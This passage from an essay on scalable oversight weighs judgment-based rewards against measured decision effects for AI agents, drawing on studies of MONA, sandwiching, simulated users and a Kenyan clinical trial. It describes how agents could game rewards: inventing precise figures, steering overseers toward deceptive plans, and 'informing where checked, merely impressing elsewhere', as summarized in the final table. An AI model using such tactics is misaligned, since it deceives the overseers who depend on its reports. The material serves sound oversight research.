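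MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot recognize. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and later proved brilliant. The researchers did not recommend the method for 2025 systems, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

The programming result may also be partly due to a good judge. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan in an interview that the model grading the tests had instructions to check only whether they were correct, but probably also favoured thorough ones. The team did not run a version without that preference.

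Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that approval can recreate the incentives it is supposed to remove. An overseer who approves of a step because she expects good results is estimating future rewards herself. If her estimates were perfect, an agent that maximized her approval one step at a time would choose the same actions as one trained on the results. If the imagined results can fool her, she will also approve of steps towards a deception. In an example Filan retold, an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer imagines the rest of the book, is fooled by the pro-AI propaganda it would contain, and approves of the opening paragraph.

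Lindner agreed that such a plan could earn the most approval, but he thought training was unlikely to find it. Training changes an agent gradually, so the early steps of the plan would have to look better to the overseer than honest work before the agent could gain anything from deception. Filan replied with an admittedly unrealistic story about a chemical-making AI system that happens to produce a mild intoxicant. The overseer foresees that she will feel good and approve of it, so she approves now, and slightly stronger versions earn slightly more approval. Lindner did not object to the story's logic, but he doubted that such cases would be common.

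They agreed that approval is dangerous when the overseer foresees that a step will lead to a high reward but does not see that the agent would get it by cheating. She has no reason to favour the step if she does not foresee the reward, and she will reject it if she foresees both the reward and the cheating. A prediction market could put her in the dangerous position, because traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary could bet on a high reward without telling her why. A slow evaluation of an agent's answer could do the same if it gave her an expected payoff without explaining how the answer would produce it.

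## What measuring the effect costs

Even when an agent cannot influence the result of a decision, a developer may not have the resources to measure how much its answer improved that decision. The bridge overseer only had to read the answer once to give the invented growth rate an 8. To score the rate's effect on the decision, someone has to find out whether the bearing is defective, then check enough other bearings to average out luck.

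### Missing and late results

Some questions have no result to check a decision against. In its 2019 talk, Ought said it is much harder to check whether someone has found a book that will help Bob than whether they have convinced him to buy one. A purchase is easy to check, but whether a book will help Bob depends on what he most needs help with and which kinds of help he prefers.

When a question has no answer to check against, the best remedy is to score a related question that does. For example, we can reward an adviser on laser eye surgery for helping a patient predict her corneal thickness more accurately, but not for helping her weigh the risks of surgery against the nuisance of glasses. Rewarding better predictions improves the rest of the advice only if both draw on the same habits.

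Other results arrive too late. If it takes ten years to find out whether a transit system works, the developer will have replaced the agent many times by then. First-year ridership is available sooner, but it is only a proxy, and a design that skimps on maintenance could still do well on it.

The developer could also use old decisions whose results are now known, but the agent may reproduce those results from its training data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, for researchers who use language models in place of human participants. Good performance on cases a model may have seen is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. The safest test cases are those that began after the model's training data ended, which excludes any that took ten years to resolve.

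### How many decisions it takes

Suppose overseers decide correctly 70 per cent of the time with an agent's answers, and a developer wants to know whether a new version raises this to 75 per cent. The usual formula for the number of decisions in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.70)² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The middle term measures how much single decisions vary by luck. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise to 90 per cent would take about 60 decisions per group, while detecting a rise to 71 per cent would take over 32,000.

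Payoffs can be noisy too. The invented growth rate lowers the bridge overseer's payoff by 10 per bearing on average, but for any one bearing it either raises the payoff by 20 or lowers it by 80. By the same standards, a developer would need about 165 bearings to establish that the invented rate does any harm.

Having each overseer decide both before and after reading the answer reduces the number of questions needed. For example, if the answers turn 8 per cent of decisions from wrong to right and 3 per cent from right to wrong, about 340 questions would be enough to detect the five-point gain over having no answer.

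A training algorithm averages many noisy rewards, so it does not need 1,250 decisions for every answer. But it needs more rewards to make the same progress when they are noisier. Ratings usually vary less, though collecting more of them cannot remove a preference that all the raters share.

A medical trial shows how large the difference can be. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, to work with or without advice from a language model. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the consultations and clearly preferred the assisted ones, which had 71 per cent higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan.

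Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the assisted group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI system, but the data were compatible with anything from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent would take about 10,800 patients per group, even if clinics and officers did not differ. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest changes in rarer events, such as hospitalization, would take more than 100,000 patients.

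The experts may have been right that the assisted care was better. Their ratings showed a clear difference after 2,000 consultations, but the effect on patients was still uncertain after more than 9,000.

### Dividing the credit

An overseer usually bases a decision on several answers. Crediting each answer with how much worse her decision would be without it gives too little credit to duplicates and too much to answers that are useful only together. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in which the question depends only on whether two random bits differ, so the two bits together answer it but either one alone is worthless.

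Suppose one of two foundries received bad steel, and every bearing it cast is defective. One subanswer names the foundry that cast a particular bearing, and another names the foundry that received the bad steel. With only one subanswer, the overseer puts the chance of a defect at 0.5 and repairs the bearing for 20. With both, she repairs it only if the names match, so her expected cost is 10. Together the subanswers save her 10, but removing either one loses all of that saving, so this method would pay 10 for each, or 20 in total.

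Guo and colleagues split such gains among the answers using the *Shapley value*, which is each answer's average contribution when the answers are added in random order. Here each subanswer gets 5, and the shares always add up to the total.

Ten subanswers can form 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs a new reader because the overseer cannot forget what she has read. Guo and colleagues instead estimated from past data what an ideal decision-maker would do with each combination. They acknowledged that this method covers only the information they had recorded and measures ideal rather than actual use.

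The Shapley value also rewards repetition. If two agents report the same decisive reading, each gets half the credit, but if one of them submits it twice as separate answers, that agent gets two-thirds. When all the subanswers come from copies of one model, the developer can avoid dividing the credit by giving every copy the score of the whole decision. Useful behavior still gets a higher reward on average, but each copy's reward depends on the others' mistakes and luck, so training needs more cases.

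### What the overseer knows and how she uses an answer

The 90 per cent answer about the bearing is worth 10.2 to an overseer who knows only that three in ten bearings are defective. If she already has an equally accurate report from an independent inspector, the answer lowers her expected loss only from 9.8 to 8.9, so it is worth 0.9. If the inspector just repeated the agent's answer, hearing it from the agent too is worth nothing.

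A group at Northwestern University that includes Jessica Hullman has developed a way to measure this in experiments. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of an AI system's answers *V* beyond people's own decisions *D* as

R(D and V) − R(D)

where *R* is the payoff that an ideal decision-maker would expect with that information. If people's decisions already reflect everything in the answers, the difference is zero.

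The researchers tested the measure with 421 people who estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI system's predictions. Two systems were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 per cent. One used only four features, which people could understand. The other used two more, which the researchers had labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people would struggle to interpret them.

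An ideal user who already had people's guesses would have gained more than twice as much from the system with the extra features as from the one without them. Real people gained only slightly more. Their errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with the extra features and 6.0 without them. When the display also highlighted features that gave people new information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. The researchers built the systems to differ in this way, so the experiment shows that the measure can work, but not how often such differences occur.

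Good answers can look useless if the overseer uses them badly. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Some consulted one of three language models, while a comparison group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, a lower rate than the comparison group's.

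Some of this loss happened because people left out symptoms when describing the problem. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, and many people did not include it in their final answer. An effect score would have been negative for many conversations in which the model gave correct information, usually along with wrong suggestions.

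Even experts' ratings of advice can be a poor guide to its effect on decisions. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers judged the advice in 918 of 1,000 serious warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the clinical officers followed it fully in only 195 cases.

The value of information is therefore an upper limit on what a real reader gains, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out. A developer can report both figures, but has to choose one as the reward. Rewarding the actual gain trains the agent to write answers that its readers can use, but may also train it to leave out anything they tend to misread. If the reward is the value of information instead, the agent has a reason to include difficult but important content, but no reason to make it understandable.

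### Decisions that nobody tested

An inspection report may also mention a blocked drain that will rust the neighbouring bearing within three years. If the developer tests only the decision about the first bearing, the agent gets no reward for mentioning the drain, and its reward falls if the overseer loses time reading about it, so training would tend to remove that sentence.

The Kenyan trial had a similar limitation. It measured treatment failure within 14 days, which captures little of the harm from high blood pressure or diabetes, because that harm takes years to appear. Agweyu and colleagues consider it an open question which outcome suits a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care.

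The developer can draw each test from a long list of decisions after the agent has answered. If the warning about the drain is worth 30 for one decision in a list of ten and nothing for the rest, its average value is 3. Guo and colleagues go further when the state to predict is fixed but the payoffs are unknown, by checking whether one source of information beats another under every proper scoring rule. If it does, it would be the better choice whatever the payoffs are. Neither method measures an answer's value for a use that nobody thought to list.

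### Practice questions and slower evaluations

A developer who cannot check the answers to the questions that matter can train and test the agent on similar questions with known answers. The overseer must not know those answers, so Ought asked its judges about texts they had never read. One question was whether a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice could have worked.

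Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called *sandwiching*, which Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The model must know more than the participants but less than the experts, who check the participants' answers. In this simple version, published answers took the experts' place. Two small groups answered exam questions and questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read. With a language model's help, accuracy rose from 57 to 75 per cent on the exam questions and from 49 to 77 per cent on the story questions. The model alone reached about 66 per cent on each.

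The researchers excluded one of the five participants in each group because these two had answered 84 and 89 per cent of the questions correctly without help. They had little left to learn from the model's answers, so including them would have lowered the measured effect even though the answers were the same.

Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn when to trust the model. An overseer with a real problem doesn't get this feedback, and the agent may treat her questions differently from practice ones.

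A slower evaluation avoids that difference because it uses the questions the overseer really asks. But at a week per question, 1,250 questions would take one engineer about 24 years, so it is more realistic as an occasional check on quicker scores.

### Simulated readers

A language model can read an answer and make the decision in a person's place within seconds. The experiments that trained agents on readers' forecasts and customers' outcomes relied on such simulated readers. Their results carry over to people only if the simulated readers react to the answers as people do.

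Language models often don't respond to an answer as people do. A later study by Zhou and colleagues repeated the game in which people see the opening of an AI system's reply and either rely on it or look up the answer. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the study's 90 questions to several language models. People had relied on 6 to 15 per cent of the replies that expressed doubt, depending on the subject. One model, Phi-3.5 mini, relied on 66 to 93 per cent of them. An agent trained with Phi-3.5 mini as its reader would gain little from honestly expressing doubt, because the model would usually rely on the reply anyway.

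The best model in the study estimated people's rates of reliance with an average error of 22.5 percentage points. Its error on the differences between subjects was 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu estimated that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better.

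A simulation can also look accurate on average and be wrong about particular tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers who asked the same GPT-4o agent to change or return orders. The agent succeeded with 31 per cent of real customers in the United States on tasks where it had always failed with simulated ones, but with only 39 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation. The gap between real and simulated success rates averaged 15 percentage points across all difficulty levels. Changing the model that played the customer also changed the agent's overall success rate by up to 9 points.

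Simulated users match real people better on ratings. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users given profiles of real people rated AI assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 on mathematics tutoring and document writing. But simulated users could agree with people's ratings because they share a taste for a confident tone, so this result doesn't show that they would make the same decisions as people. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did better than real people using the same models, and that the simulated patients' results only weakly predicted which cases real people would get right.

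Simulations also tend to find effects that do not exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant with people. Suppose a developer tests 100 changes to an agent, of which ten really help readers. At those rates, the simulation would show a benefit for eight of the ten, but also for about 75 of the other 90. A change that passed the test would be no more likely to help than one picked at random.

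Even a simulated reader with high average accuracy can bias the result if its errors are related to the feature under study. For example, one that is right about most people but gives slightly too much weight to confident wording will make every confident answer look more useful than it is. Adding more simulated readers of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

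Hullman and colleagues recommend combining real and simulated decisions. One such estimate is

average real effect − λ × (average simulated effect on the same cases − average simulated effect on many more cases)

where the researcher chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose the real effect averages 4 over 100 cases, while the simulated effect averages 9 on those cases and 8 over 10,000. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3. The simulation's general optimism cancels out, and it contributes only the information that the 100 cases were slightly easier than usual.

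Simulated decisions have so far only slightly reduced the number of real ones needed. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 real ones was at most as informative as having 11,275 real ones. A gain of that size would reduce the 1,250 real decisions in each group to about 1,100. With unlimited simulated decisions, the sample's effective size grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real results, so halving the number of real decisions would require a correlation of about 0.7.

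### Predicting the effect from the text

The developer could also measure the effects of several thousand answers and train a model to predict a new answer's effect from its wording. This takes less computation than simulating a decision for each new answer, and the model learns from real improvements instead of people's impressions. If longer answers did not help readers in the data, training does not reward the model for favouring length.

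But the model's prediction still depends on the answer's text, and a measured growth rate of 0.31 millimetres a year looks the same as an invented one. Suppose nine in ten growth rates in the data were measured and worth 10.2 each, while the rest were invented and worth −10. The model's best prediction for any growth rate is then 8.2, so an agent trained on this prediction can earn 8.2 by inventing a figure whenever it has no measurement. Training again rewards precise detail whether or not it was measured, even though the data contained only true effects.

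Measuring the new agent's answers and retraining the model would reveal the change, but the model still could not distinguish measured growth rates from invented ones. If half of the growth rates are now invented, the prediction for all of them falls to 0.1, so an agent that has measured the crack loses its reward too. To tell the figures apart, the model needs something besides the text, such as the inspection records.

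Models may also be poor at predicting effects. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, reward models and GPT-4o did little better than chance at picking the more helpful plan, though a model trained on measured effects instead of preferences might do better. Brevity and similarity to the question, which guided people's choices, did not predict helpfulness.

### Mixing cheap scores with measured effects

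A mixed design gives every answer a cheap score and measures the effect of a random sample. The cheap score can be the overseer's rating, a simulated reader's result or a trained model's prediction. Hullman and colleagues describe a statistical method that corrects such scores using the known chance that a person checks each case. A developer could apply the same idea to rewards. If *J* is the cheap score in units of payoff, *E* the measured effect and *π* the chance of a check, an unchecked answer earns *J* and a checked one earns

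J + (E − J)/π

The average reward is then exactly *E*, however wrong the cheap score is. Suppose the developer checks one answer in fifty, and the answer with the invented growth rate has a cheap score of 8 and an effect of −10. Its reward is 8 when unchecked and −892 when checked, which averages −10 at that rate of checking.

Scoring an answer by its looks helps only if the score is usually close to the effect. An answer with a score of 8 and an effect of 10 gets a reward of 8 if unchecked and 108 if checked. If unchecked answers got nothing, the same answer would have to get 500 when checked, which would keep the average reward the same but make it much noisier. For the invented figure, the misleading score adds noise, because the penalty without it would be only −500. The correction also requires every answer to have some chance of being checked, so it cannot cover questions whose effects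 nobody can measure.

| | Judgment score | Effect score | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rewards | Seeming informative to the overseer | Improving a particular reader's decisions or forecasts on the tested questions | The same improvement on questions somebody might check, and a high cheap score on the rest |
| What it needs | One reading per answer | A known result or a trusted slow evaluation, a comparison without the answer, and often hundreds or thousands of decisions | A cheap score for every answer and measured effects for a random sample |
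| How an agent can game it | Add detail, confidence or apparent novelty, and omit what the overseer won't miss | Steer the reader without informing her, influence the result or the evaluator, and neglect untested uses | Inform on questions that somebody could check and merely impress on the others |
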